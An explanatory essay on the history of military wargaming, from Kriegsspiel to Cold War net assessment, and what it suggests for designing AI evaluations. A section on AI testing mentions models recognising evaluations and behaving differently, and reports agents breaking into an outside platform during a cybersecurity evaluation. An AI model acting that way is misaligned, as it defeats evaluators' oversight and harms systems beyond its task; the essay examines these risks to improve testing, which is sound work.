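# What military wargaming learned about surprise, and what carries over to AI evaluation

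## What surprise means in a wargame and in an AI evaluation

In a wargame, people make decisions for opposing sides of a simulated conflict and face the consequences, without moving real forces. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), the modern form began in Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote instructions for a *Kriegsspiel* (German for wargame) and the chief of the general staff introduced it to the army. Armed forces have since used such games to train officers, test plans, and look for enemy moves that their planners had missed. People who test AI systems similarly need to look for what they missed, because a test covers only what its designers thought to include.

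Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, gave a much-quoted statement of the problem in his 1987 essay "The Role of War Games and Exercises", which the economics blog Conversable Economist excerpts at length. He first listed the ordinary advantages of games: they hold people's attention, players learn the map faster, and someone playing a Russian leader can mock official policy with little risk. He thought none of these showed that analysis alone could not, in principle, reach the same results. For that, he relied on what he called an impossibility theorem, which says that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can draw up "a list of the things that would never occur to him".

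The theorem applies to one person's thinking, so adding a second player helps. An opponent may immediately think of something that would never occur to the planner, and a wargame gives that opponent separate information and a motive to find what the planner missed. Once the opponent makes the move, the planner has to respond to it. William McCarty Little of the US Navy had made much the same argument in 1912, when he attributed the power of wargames to "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room".

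A second player may not help, though, if both players come from the same staff college, because their lists will largely overlap. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that officers with a common background may limit the quality of a game. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* says that different participants produce different insights, but that all of them should be qualified, and that there is little scientific evidence that uninformed players add anything of value. In the talk *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*, Downes-Martin (2009), a professor at the US Naval War College, pointed out that few people available to play red can really think like decision-makers from another culture. He advised letting red ignore the enemy's habits and be as dangerous as the enemy's equipment permits. That is probably enough for finding holes in a plan, but not for predicting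 what a particular government will do.

### Three kinds of surprise

Surprises differ in where the planning went wrong. An option may be unimagined, meaning nobody thought of it; discounted, meaning planners listed it but judged it improbable; or excluded, meaning everyone knew about it but the test's designers left it out.

More imagination can prevent only the surprises that come from failing to imagine something. Brown and Paxson (1975), in *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games*, a study for the research institute RAND, examined why the results of some planning games had diverged from later events. They blamed unforeseen policy changes, unforeseen technology, unrealistic assumptions about how fast forces could retire old weapons and develop new ones, and "too limited a menu of choices". A more inventive player might have anticipated the first two, but still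 could not have made a move that was not on the menu.

Designers sometimes accept this limitation knowingly. Perla (2007), in *Wargaming and analysis*, described a game about Al Qaeda and the United States in which players committed wooden blocks and poker chips through a set of action cards. The cards made play quick and kept attention on a few strategic choices, but they also stopped players from inventing new kinds of action. Perla openly acknowledged this restriction as a trade-off for speed, although he had argued for nearly twenty years that wargames were the way to learn "what we don't know we don't know".

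Perla's remarks on Iraq illustrate a discounted option. He said many wargamers were not surprised that an insurgency followed the invasion, although he could not claim to have foreseen its details. The idea was already in circulation, but decision-makers gave it little weight. Controllers can make the same error in a game by nudging results towards the average, a practice called moderation. The UK Ministry of Defence allows moderation for training but warns that it can hide how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck.

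Excluding an option can be sensible. A game has only a few days to address a few questions, and if the red player sinks the transports on the first morning, a thousand people may have nothing left to practise. It becomes a problem when the sponsor later treats the plan as having survived a move that nobody was allowed to make. Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American exercise, became notorious because its sponsor was accused of this.

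### The parts of a wargame

Suppose a navy has to land supplies at a single port within ten days and runs a wargame to test its plan. Officers playing the navy's own side form the blue cell, the red cell plays the enemy, and a white cell of controllers runs the game and rules on results. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the choice of red to Cold War simulations at RAND, where it stood for the Soviet Union. Usage varies. In the British handbook, white means diplomats, aid organisations and similar groups, and NATO's handbook recommends naming each team after whoever it represents.

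Blue expects air raids and submarines. On the second day, red hires away the crews of the harbour's tugs.

Someone now has to decide what happens next, which is called adjudication. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes four methods, which could give four different answers here. In rigid adjudication, set rules and data determine the result, so if the rules don't cover tugs, the ships dock on time. In free adjudication, the controllers use their judgement, and one who has worked in a port may rule that the largest ships must wait for calm weather. In semi-rigid adjudication, a controller starts from the rules but can overrule them. In consensual adjudication, players and controllers agree on the result, so blue helps decide how badly it has been hurt. Dice can also settle some questions, such as how many crews take the money.

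Red could try this only because the game allowed free play, in which each side may choose any move open to it and nobody has fixed the outcome. In a scripted game, red follows a list of planned events, such as an air raid on day three and a submarine on day five. NATO Allied Command Transformation considers scripted events a legitimate way to put players under pressure, and one that gives organisers more control. A script is adequate for drilling a staff in handling air raids, but it would include the tugs only if its writer had already thought of them.

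A red team does related work outside the game by looking for weaknesses in the plan itself. In this case, it might have asked who employs the tug crews while the plan was being drafted. *Wargame Related Acronyms and Terms*, a practitioners' glossary, uses "red team" for this group and "red cell" for the opposing side in the game, though military staffs often use the terms interchangeably.

If blue fails to land the supplies, the navy learns that the plan has a flaw, but it learns much less if blue succeeds. Downes-Martin describes a wargame as a single path through an enormous space of possible decisions, and concludes that it can supply evidence against a proposal but never for it. That overstates the point a little, since ten hard-fought games without a failure should raise confidence somewhat. The same asymmetry holds for AI evaluation, where one success shows that a model can do something,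 while a run of failures may only show that the testers tried the wrong things.

### The parts of an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. For example, the developer of a new frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, might want to know whether criminals could use it to steal from company networks. The developer begins with a threat model, which states the harms, actors and methods that the test will examine. In this example, the threat is a lone outsider stealing customer records from a medium-sized firm. The developer then turns this threat into a task the model can attempt, using a practice network of twenty machines, one of which holds a file of invented records.

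Elicitation means bringing out the model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra training and repeated attempts. A model that fails with one attempt and no tools may succeed with fifty attempts and a network scanner. The scorer, in this case a short program, checks whether the model has obtained the file. The developer has also set a threshold, say five successes in twenty attempts, for deciding whether to release the model, release it with more safeguards, or hold it back.

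All three kinds of surprise can occur here. The model might try to email the firm's help desk for a new password, but the practice network has no help desk, so the designers have excluded one of the most common tricks attackers use. Or it might find the records in a forgotten backup. If the scorer accepts only the original file, the log will show a failure even though a real thief would have got the data. The log could also show a success only because the engineers who built the network left a password in a setup file and the model used it. That success would be a test artefact, meaning that it came from how the test was built and would not occur outside it.

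Wargaming has a version of the elicitation problem. When a game concerns a new weapon or concept, hardly anyone is expert in it, and Downes-Martin observes that the game then shows how novices struggle with it, and little about what skilled users would do. The players may not realise they are novices. In one game, several claimed world-class expertise in twenty or more novel concepts. Treating such a game as a test of the concept is the same mistake as prompting a model badly and reporting the poor result as the limit of its ability.

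However, the comparison between the two fields has a serious flaw. In a wargame, red is a person playing an opponent, but in an AI evaluation the thing under test may itself choose moves. Perla's revised definition of wargaming put human players and their decisions first, and he added that by players he meant people. NATO Allied Command Transformation does not count an event as a wargame if an automated system makes the decisions. Unlike the navy's plan for the port, a model may recognise that it is probably being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It may also act outside the task, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.

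There is good evidence that models can reason about an opponent. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a tournament in which Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini played out simulated nuclear crises. Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of its games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. Gemini also deliberately tried to seem unpredictable in 29% of its turns, compared with 14% for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. This bred distrust and worked less well than Claude's handling of its signals. The tournament tested only bluffing against a rival in a game, which is different from bluffing an evaluator, but evaluators can no longer assume that models lack the ability.

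The same ability might be useful to planners. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) quotes Schelling's theorem and suggests that artificial players, with goals of their own and without decades of military habit, could overcome the limit it describes. Its evidence comes mostly from competitive games, where the rules fix the legal moves in advance. Success in these games shows that a machine can find value in moves that people had discounted, but it is weaker evidence that a machine can find moves nobody had imagined.

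### From an idea to a changed plan

Thinking of the tugs is not enough to help the navy. An option has to pass five stages: someone imagines it, the organisers allow it, the adjudicator or scorer treats it fairly, someone reports it, and the sponsor acts on it. The table follows one option through each of the two invented examples. Its last column gives an option's chance of passing each stage if it has passed all the earlier ones. The scheme is only an aid to comparing cases and is not established in the wargaming literature. The numbers are illustrative.

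| Stage | Port game | Network test | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined | Red thinks of the tug crews | A tester or the model thinks of the help desk | 0.3 |
| Allowed | Controllers accept the move | The practice network includes a help desk | 0.8 |
| Scored fairly | The ruling reflects what a port without tugs can do | The scorer counts records stolen this way | 0.5 |
| Reported | The move appears in the game report | The method appears in the test report | 0.9 |
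| Acted on | The navy brings its own tugs | The developer adds a safeguard | 0.5 |

Because each figure is conditional on the ones above it, the chance that the option does any good is their product:

0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.054

That is roughly one time in nineteen. Doubling the chance of imagining the option, from 0.3 to 0.6, raises the product to 0.108, and so does doubling the chance of fair scoring, from 0.5 to 1. Even if the red cell were certain to imagine the option, the product would be only 0.18 with the other four stages unchanged.

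The two improvements may take very different amounts of time. In CIMSEC's *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, a practising red commander writes that players who fight the same war repeatedly learn the weaknesses of both sides. This is a good but slow way to raise the first number, whereas adding tugs to the rules might take a day.

Two cases in the British handbook illustrate the last stages. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British force across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. The UK Ministry of Defence attributes the later changes of plan in large part to one of the game's architects, who made sure that the results were raised in Parliament. It also credits the game with helping to defeat Germany's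 first campaign in 1914. That is a strong claim to make for one exercise held nine years earlier, and the handbook was written to revive wargaming.

The other case comes from business. Near the end of the Cold War, FMC Corporation, which built armoured vehicles, held a game to assess a merger with a division of General Dynamics. The team playing FMC could not reach a deal and came to prefer a different partner. The head of the company disagreed and had the game rerun several times with new assumptions, but the outcome was always the same. When he finally asked why nobody had told him the merger was a bad idea, an employee answered, "Because it was your idea, boss". If that answer was honest, people at FMC had seen the problem before the game began, and the game gave them a way to report it.

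The arithmetic changes one number and holds the rest fixed, but in practice the numbers change together, because rules and scoring programs handle strange ideas worst. If hiring more imaginative testers doubled the first figure to 0.6 but brought in options so odd that the chance of fair scoring fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the product would still be 0.054.

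## Naval and crisis games from 1919 to 1964

Between the world wars, the US Naval War College had its students, who were serving naval officers, fight the same future war year after year. Their opponent was usually Japan, which the navy called Orange. Britain was Red, although hardly anyone expected to fight it. For *Winning a Future War*, a history the navy commissioned, Friedman (2017) examined every surviving game from the college's senior course. He concluded that the navy used the games to experiment with tactics and plans as well as to teach.

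### How the college ran its games

A game began with the staff describing a situation. Each student then wrote an "Estimate of the Situation", which set out the mission, the courses of action open to each side, and a decision with its reasons. The staff criticised these estimates and gave each side an approved one to play from. Students typically played at least eight games during their time at the college, most lasting no more than a few days. Each class also spent a month on a "big game", usually a campaign across the Pacific.

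Campaigns took place on charts. Each player drew the intended movements of a force on tracing paper, and a plotter copied the tracings onto a master chart to see whether forces had met. Opposing commanders sat in separate rooms and sent their orders as written messages, with delays for coding and transmission. When fleets met, the director could move the fighting to a game board, where each move represented three minutes. McHugh, a member of the college's staff, recalled in an oral history that curtains and screens divided the forces until they came into view. A player commanding a submarine could look at the board only when the submarine surfaced. The staff reminded players who wanted to know more that "every commander always suffers from lack of information".

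From 1922 the college used tables that converted gunfire into damage. The unit was one penetrating hit from a 14-inch gun. The staff gave real ships a "life" measured in such hits and rated other weapons against the same unit. If a battleship with a life of twenty hits took five, for example, it had lost 25% of its life, which the umpires rounded down to 20%. The college then compared whole fleets with a simple product:

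fighting strength = total hitting power × total life

Both terms grow with the number of ships, so among similar ships a fleet's strength grows with the square of its numbers. Until 1936 the United States had fifteen battleships to Japan's nine, which gives a strength ratio of 225 to 81, or nearly three to one. If Japanese submarines and aircraft disabled five of the American battleships as they crossed the Pacific, the ratio would fall to 100 to 81. Officers playing Japan therefore had a strong reason to wear the American fleet down before the main battle, and the real Japanese navy planned to do the same.

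The numbers were less exact than they looked. Admiral William Sims, the college's president, used this method to argue that the naval treaty of 1922 left the British fleet stronger than the American one. According to Friedman, the college had credited the main British gun with too high a muzzle velocity, and with a realistic figure the American battleships came out ahead. The rules also made no allowance for a single lucky hit, like those that blew up HMS *Hood* and the USS *Arizona* in 1941. The staff revised the rules every year using comments from the fleet, but the fleet, like the staff, had never fought a war with carriers.

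### What the games changed

For years the navy planned to sail straight from Hawaii to the Philippines when war broke out, a plan known as the "through ticket to Manila". The route ran through islands that Japan controlled. In the big game of 1933, the American fleet fought its way to a harbour in the southern Philippines and arrived still stronger than the Japanese fleet, but torpedoes had damaged most of its battleships, which stayed afloat only by pumping. The harbour had no dry dock, and the nearest American base that could repair a battleship was Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. The damaged Japanese ships could go home for repairs. Captain Wilbur van Auken, the college's head of research, concluded that Japan would end up with the stronger fleet in the Far East, just as if it had won the battle.

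The college's president sent this analysis to the Chief of Naval Operations, the navy's senior officer. As far as the war planners' records show, no other game material went to him. By 1935 the planners had replaced the direct voyage with a step-by-step advance in which the fleet would seize islands and build bases along the way. The Marines took up amphibious assault, and the navy eventually built floating dry docks that it could tow across the ocean. Japan's option of crippling the fleet without winning a battle had passed all five stages described earlier, from someone imagining it to the sponsor acting on it.

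Friedman doubts that the navy would have accepted the new plan without the 1933 game. His evidence is partly circumstantial because he had no files of correspondence between the college and the war planners. Some officers had already doubted the direct voyage, and the game may have helped mainly by giving them something to show the others, much as the game at FMC Corporation did for employees who disliked the merger. The college gained little from its success. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Friedman writes that the navy soon moved the college into its education system and stopped asking for its views on new warships.

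In 1922 Roscoe MacFall, a student at the college, devised a circular formation that let a fleet meet attacks from any direction. His classmate Chester Nimitz persuaded the fleet to try it, and by 1930 it was standard. In the games, aircraft losses were huge and flight decks were frequently damaged. Friedman credits the games with encouraging the navy to train more pilots and build decks that crews could repair quickly. According to another Hoover Institution essay, the games mainly influenced the generation of officers who played them, since the traditional navy often dismissed the results. When the United States entered the war, all but one of the navy's admirals had attended the college. Several who were not aviators, including Raymond Spruance, later commanded carriers successfully.

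### Was only the kamikaze a surprise?

Nimitz commanded the Pacific Fleet for most of World War II. In *An Address to Naval War College* (1960), he told students that so many people had fought Japan in the college's game rooms, in so many ways, that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise". His one exception was the kamikaze, the Japanese pilots who deliberately crashed into ships. *Sea History* (2020) says he was playing to his audience. Readers can check his claim against Friedman's survey of the games.

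| Feature of the Pacific war | What the surviving games contained |
|---|---|
| Battles between carriers | Many examples |
| Night torpedo attacks | Many examples, but rules that missed how confusing night fighting is |
| Advance from island to island | Seizure of island bases in the big games from 1935 |
| Submarine war on Japanese trade | Small-scale versions only |
| Fighting alongside allies | Nothing before 1941 |
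| Fighters directed by radar | Nothing |
| Surprise air attack on Pearl Harbor | Nothing |
| Suicide attacks by aircraft | Nothing |
| Japanese refusal to make terms once beaten | Nothing |

Nimitz's claim holds up fairly well for the kinds of battle officers would have to fight, which is probably what he had in mind. It fails for the attack that began the war and for the way the war ended. Some gaps are easy to excuse, since the navy began experimenting with radar only in 1939. Others came from the design of the games, which left out the enemy government's politics, so nobody had to consider what Japan's leaders would do after losing their fleet.

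The kamikaze campaign grew out of a shortage of trained pilots. The Center for Naval Analyses' *Defense Against Kamikaze Attacks in World War II* (1971) reports that Japan lost 243 aircraft in 373 attack sorties during the Battle of the Philippine Sea in June 1944. Conventional attacks were already close to suicidal, and the kamikaze attacks began that October. A postwar U.S. Naval Institute article describes them as a calculated exchange. On 16 April 1945, for example, American defenders shot down about 210 of 220 attacking aircraft, but one of the others hit the carrier *Intrepid*, which had to go home for repairs.

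An American player could have followed this reasoning, given the right figures for Japanese pilots, but officers assumed that Japan would train replacements in large numbers, as their own navy did. Friedman observes that the college tended to treat enemies as Americans who spoke other languages. He also doubts that adding kamikazes would have made an enormous difference to the games, which already included mass air attacks.

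Suppose each player in a wargame independently has a 1% chance of thinking of a certain move. The chance that at least one of n players thinks of it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for a hundred players and 95% for three hundred. Two decades of classes can therefore turn up many unlikely ideas. But if a shared assumption reduces each player's chance to zero, adding players doesn't help.

A large archive of games is also easy to overrate in hindsight. In one game the American commander sent a carrier to raid Tokyo, and in April 1942 American bombers took off from the carrier *Hornet* and raided the city. Friedman cannot tell whether the game influenced the raid. In twenty years of games, a historian can find a precedent for much of what happened later, but this shows only that someone once tried the move, not that the navy expected it.

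### Pearl Harbor

The college's method discouraged anything as risky as the attack on Pearl Harbor. Students learned to weigh possible gains against probable losses, and under the rules an alert defence could have inflicted heavy losses on the attackers. The Japanese themselves thought they might lose several carriers. A student playing Orange who proposed the raid would probably have had trouble justifying it to the staff.

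*Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941* (Cox, 2021) reports that American carriers made mock attacks on Pearl Harbor in at least four major exercises in the 1920s and 1930s, and achieved surprise every time. In the best-known case, on a Sunday morning in February 1932, Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell launched aircraft from two carriers off Oahu, the island where the base stands, and caught the defenders unprepared.

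Senior admirals understood the danger. James Richardson, who commanded the fleet until early 1941, argued so forcefully against keeping it in Hawaii that President Roosevelt dismissed him. His successor, Husband Kimmel, asked for more long-range patrols and stronger air defences. He received almost nothing, either because Washington gave priority to the Atlantic or because the equipment did not yet exist. About two weeks before the attack, Kimmel sent the carrier *Lexington* 200 miles north of Oahu to rehearse a strike on the base. The Japanese later launched their aircraft from the same position. Washington cut the exercise short for fear of provoking Japan, and the navy cancelled a mock air raid due on 29 November.

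The raid had therefore passed the first four stages and failed mainly at the last, when people who knew about the weakness did not correct it. How much Kimmel was to blame is still disputed. The first official inquiry held that he should have searched the most likely approach with the 69 long-range patrol aircraft on Oahu. Cox, who directed the navy's history office, is more sympathetic, citing shortages of crews and spare parts, and weather that would probably have hidden the Japanese fleet anyway.

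The exercises also gave little idea of how destructive a real attack would be. American carriers operated singly, but Japan sent six together. American torpedoes needed deeper water than the harbour offered, and no American knew that the Japanese had solved this problem in late October. Kimmel expected bombs, which he thought were much less dangerous to a battleship than torpedoes. The mock raids had given good evidence that carriers could arrive unseen, but the umpires could not account for the damage from shallow-water torpedoes because they did not know Japan had them.

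In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who worked at RAND, argued that American officials had plenty of evidence of Japanese intentions, but that it reached them among a mass of irrelevant and misleading reports. In his foreword, Schelling blamed the surprise on a tendency "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". He argued that a contingency people have not studied looks strange to them, so they think it unlikely and see no reason to study it.

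The exercises complicate Schelling's explanation, because the admirals in Hawaii were familiar with the idea of a carrier raid. His explanation fits Washington somewhat better. None of the warnings Kimmel received from Washington named Pearl Harbor as a possible target, and the order to send fighters away from Hawaii suggested to him that his superiors were not worried about an attack there. An exercise can make an option familiar to its participants without making it familiar to the people who control the money and aircraft.

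### The Japanese rehearsal for Midway

The Japanese navy also had a long tradition of wargaming. CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* describes how its officers came to use games as evidence for plans their leaders already favoured. In the most famous example, in May 1942, Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto's staff gathered aboard the battleship *Yamato* to rehearse the capture of Midway, an American-held atoll.

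During the game, land-based American bombers attacked the Japanese carriers while the carriers' aircraft were striking Midway. The umpire, Lieutenant Commander Masatake Okumiya, rolled dice and ruled that nine hits had sunk the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who presided, reduced the hits to three, which left *Akagi* damaged and *Kaga* sunk. *Kaga* then returned to play for the next phase, an invasion of Fiji and New Caledonia. A month later, Japan lost both ships and two other carriers in the real Battle of Midway.

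The story of the dice comes from *Midway: The Battle That Doomed Japan* (1955), which Okumiya wrote with Mitsuo Fuchida, an air commander who was aboard *Akagi* during the battle. Historians no longer trust Fuchida on several points. *Shattered Sword* (2005), by Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, uses Japanese records to reject his claim that the carriers were about five minutes from launching a great counter-attack when American dive-bombers struck. That dispute is about the battle, though, and the dice story rests on the account of Okumiya, who threw them. Ugaki died in 1945, ten years before the book was published, so he could not respond to it.

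Ugaki's reduction from nine hits to three is easier to defend than it sounds in the story. High-altitude bombers rarely hit a moving ship, and on 4 June aircraft based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers repeatedly without scoring a hit. Dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage. The Newport rules would also have given the wrong result. Friedman notes that under those rules, single dive-bomb hits would have wrecked the four carriers' flight decks but could not have sunk the ships.

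Controllers sometimes have good reason to revive lost ships, as they did in Millennium Challenge 2002, but when they return a ship to the game, as the Japanese did with *Kaga*, the staff needs to record what the loss meant for the plan. According to Fuchida and Okumiya, Ugaki asked what the carriers would do if an enemy fleet caught them while their aircraft were attacking Midway, and received a vague answer. The warning may have had some effect, because on the morning of the battle the Japanese commander kept about half his aircraft in reserve in case American ships appeared. But the plan still depended on the American carriers arriving late. The failure to act on this problem mattered more than any unfairness in the scoring, which is what people usually criticize.

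### Two games at RAND

Planners had even less experience to draw on for nuclear war. In the mid-1950s, two groups at RAND designed rival versions of the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, reconstructs both from the archives.

RAND's mathematicians wanted to express politics, economics and psychology as quantities so that they could analyse the contest with game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. The social scientists objected that this only hid human judgement in the definitions of the variables rather than removing it. In their own version, players acted as governments and could respond to events much more freely, in a setting that the designers made as realistic as they could.

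The two versions produced opposite results. Players of the mathematical game used nuclear weapons several times. In one case the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing an invented Middle East, then occupied both countries. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the social scientists' game. W. P. Davison later described a sense of "crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in lectures and publications became cautious when they had to make the decisions themselves.

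*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* argues that realism produced this restraint by engaging the players' emotions and so their moral intuitions. That is plausible, but comparing two games cannot establish it, because the games differed in rules and players as well as realism. The article accepts that the players may also have held back out of self-interest.

Both designs had drawbacks as ways to find overlooked options. The occupation of two superpowers by a bystander was unexpected, but it probably resulted from the values the designers had assigned to outcomes, which is a failure of scoring. The mathematicians never found a satisfactory way to turn human behaviour into numbers, and their game failed. The role-played game probably gave a better picture of how officials might behave in a crisis. But the responsibility that made its players careful may also have discouraged them from trying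 strange moves, which would make the game weakest at the first stage, imagining such moves. The role-played format still spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the State Department.

### The SIGMA games of 1964

By the 1960s the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had their own office for political and military games. It held two on Vietnam in 1964, SIGMA I in April and SIGMA II in September. The players examined whether gradually increasing American bombing of North Vietnam could make it stop supporting the insurgency in the South. The players in September included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force.

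In both games the North answered the bombing by sending more men and supplies south. The American side then had to choose between a larger war and a humiliating retreat. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, drew on SIGMA II that October in a memorandum arguing against escalation, but he was in a small minority. Sustained bombing of the North began in March 1965, and American combat troops landed the same month. In the Hoover Institution's *Games People Play* (2024), the wargaming scholar Jacquelyn Schneider discusses why officials continued despite years of games that pointed to no good outcome.

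SIGMA failed at the last stage, and poor communication cannot explain it, because several of the officials who shaped Vietnam policy had played in the game themselves. Before Pearl Harbor, by contrast, the officers who had seen the danger had to persuade distant superiors. One reason for SIGMA's failure may be that the game cast doubt on the plan without making any alternative more attractive. The 1933 game at Newport had left planners with another route to the same goal, but an official who took SIGMA seriously had to consider giving up the goal.

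Officials also had reason to doubt the result. Each game followed a single course of events, and controllers used their own judgement to decide how much the bombing hurt the North. LeMay blamed the restrictions on targets and thought heavier bombing would have worked. The games had tested gradual bombing, so their results could not refute him.

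## Net assessment and rival intelligence estimates since 1973

The SIGMA players had only a few days to examine a war that went on for years. A game that short cannot show slow changes, such as a rival's navy growing or its economy weakening, and it usually takes each side's forces as given. From 1973, a small Pentagon office studied these changes. Its method, net assessment, compares two competitors over the long term to find asymmetries and trends. It diagnoses problems but does not prescribe solutions. "Net" means weighing each side's strengths against the other's, so a thousand new tanks count for less if the opponent has just bought ten thousand anti-tank missiles.

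### How Andrew Marshall compared two rivals

Andrew Marshall, who developed the method, joined RAND in 1949 and moved to the White House in the early 1970s to work for Henry Kissinger. In March 1973 President Nixon ordered a series of national net assessments in the National Security Council directive *Program for National Net Assessment* (1973). Another National Security Council memo on the programme cited bureaucratic obstacles and suggested giving up unless an organised effort began within a couple of months. *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, traces the Office of Net Assessment to an agreement between Kissinger and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger. Marshall directed the office until January 2015, when he was 93.

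An ordinary planning study might estimate how many bombers the United States needed to destroy a list of targets. Marshall wanted to know how American bombers and Soviet air defences had developed together, what each had cost, and which side would find it harder to keep up. According to a summary by USAID, the American aid agency, a 1990 report by the Institute for Defense Analyses described net assessments as comparisons between two or more sides, covering patterns of behaviour that went back twenty years or more.

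Choosing what to compare was difficult. The United States needed its navy to keep the Atlantic open, while the Soviet navy could do a great deal of damage just by closing it, so ship counts were a poor guide to who would succeed. In a 1974 memo that the Department of Defense (1974) later declassified, a reviewer told the preparer of a naval net assessment that its message was essentially correct but its measures were "still rather crude". The reviewer warned that anyone moderately sophisticated could attack them, and also questioned how the assessment described the two navies' missions. Marshall's office took an interest in how Soviet officers scored the balance, because Soviet leaders would act on their own calculations, not American ones.

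Marshall also dropped the assumption that the rival was a single rational actor. A government contains many organisations with their own budgets, habits and memories, and its purchases partly reflect bargaining among them. American analysts in the early Cold War expected the Soviet Union to build a large force that could reach the United States. As the National Institute for Public Policy (2024) recounts, Soviet planners instead built relatively few intercontinental weapons and put more into shorter-range ones. Schlesinger, then a colleague of Marshall's at RAND, suspected that the German invasion of 1941 had left them preoccupied with an attack from Western Europe. Marshall and another RAND analyst, Joseph Loftus, reached similar conclusions from long-term patterns in Soviet military spending.

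This way of thinking widens the option space, the set of actions a planner considers possible, by adding things a rival might do out of habit that make little sense to an outsider. But almost any decision can look like a habit once it has been made, so the approach is more useful when the analyst identifies the habit early and says what the organisation will probably buy next.

Marshall described net assessment as diagnostic, and his assessments were not supposed to recommend particular forces. This was partly for a practical reason: an office that recommended a bomber would have pleased the air force but antagonised everyone competing for the same money, and each service would have had a motive to withhold data. He did not always keep to this rule. In 1976 he and James Roche, a member of his staff, wrote a paper on how to compete with the Soviet Union. Marshall thought American bombers were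 useful partly because they encouraged Soviet leaders to keep spending heavily on air defence, which left less money for offensive forces.

### How heavy was the Soviet military burden?

This strategy of raising the rival's costs made sense only if the Soviet Union was already under strain. Economists measure the strain as a share of gross national product (GNP), the total value of what a country produces:

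burden = military spending ÷ GNP

The figures for Soviet defence spending and GNP were secret or unreliable. The Soviet government published a defence budget that left out most of the cost of weapons. CIA analysts therefore counted Soviet troops, ships and missiles, estimated what these would cost in the United States, and converted many of the results into roubles. Until 1976 they estimated that defence took about 6–8% of Soviet GNP, not much more than the American share at the time.

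Schlesinger and Marshall found the CIA's low estimate of the Soviet defence burden hard to believe, because the Soviet Union had a much smaller economy than the United States but forces about as large or larger. In 1976 new information led the CIA to roughly double its estimate of Soviet military spending in roubles, which raised its estimate of the burden to 11–13% of GNP. The analysts had overestimated how efficient Soviet arms factories were, so the same tanks and missiles had cost about twice as much as they thought. Hardly any of the increase came from finding more weapons.

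Marshall thought the new figure was still too low. His office supported research by outside economists, including the émigré Igor Birman, who argued that the CIA was overvaluing Soviet output. For example, if the American economy is 100 units, the Soviet economy is 60, and Soviet military spending is 9, the military burden on the Soviet economy is 9 ÷ 60, or 15%. If the Soviet economy is only 40 units, the same spending is a burden of 22.5%. Adding 3 units for costs that a defence budget usually leaves out, such as subsidies to allies and spare factory capacity held for wartime, raises the burden to 12 ÷ 40, or 30%.

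These figures are only illustrative. If analysts had overvalued all Soviet goods, including weapons, by the same proportion, correcting the mistake would shrink both numbers and leave the burden unchanged. Marshall's argument holds only if Soviet weapons were closer to Western quality than Soviet shoes and tractors were. They probably were, but nobody could say by how much.

| Estimate of the Soviet military burden | Share of GNP |
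|---|---|
| CIA, before 1976 | 6–8% |
| CIA, after the 1976 revision | 11–13% |
| CIA, late 1980s | 15–17% |
| Marshall, including indirect costs | Roughly 30% or more |
| Mikhail Gorbachev's public figure in 1990, converted to GNP | About 13% |
| Gorbachev's memoirs, for military production | 20% |

Gorbachev said in 1990 that the military took 18% of Soviet national income. The Soviet definition left out most services and came to about seven-tenths of GNP, so his figure corresponds to roughly 13% of GNP. In his memoirs he gives a higher number and says it surprised him. Soviet planners set prices by decree, and few officials saw the full accounts, so historians may never find a single correct figure in the archives.

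Marshall was right that the early estimates were much too low and that the burden was a serious Soviet weakness. The evidence for 30% is much weaker, and the figure depends heavily on which indirect costs one includes. This mattered less for his purpose, since even a 15% burden was several times that of most Western European countries. But nobody could predict from the burden alone what Soviet leaders would do about it. They could have cut spending, kept paying, or started a war while they still had the advantage, and few people in the 1970s expected them to give up Eastern Europe without a fight.

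### Three panels and a rival estimate

In the same year as the CIA's revision, a group of outside experts reached a far more alarming conclusion about Soviet power than Marshall had. Critics had complained for some time that the National Intelligence Estimates, the agreed judgements of the American intelligence agencies, made the Soviet Union look too weak. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist and the husband of the Pearl Harbor historian Roberta Wohlstetter, argued that American officials had repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, and he had a good case for the 1960s.

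A board of outside advisers to the president asked the CIA for a competing assessment. William Colby, the CIA's director, refused in 1975 because he doubted that a temporary group could do better than the agencies. His successor, George H. W. Bush, approved the experiment in May 1976. Sixteen outsiders received the same secret data as the government's analysts. They divided into three panels, which studied Soviet air defences against low-flying aircraft, the accuracy of Soviet long-range missiles, and Soviet strategic policy and objectives.

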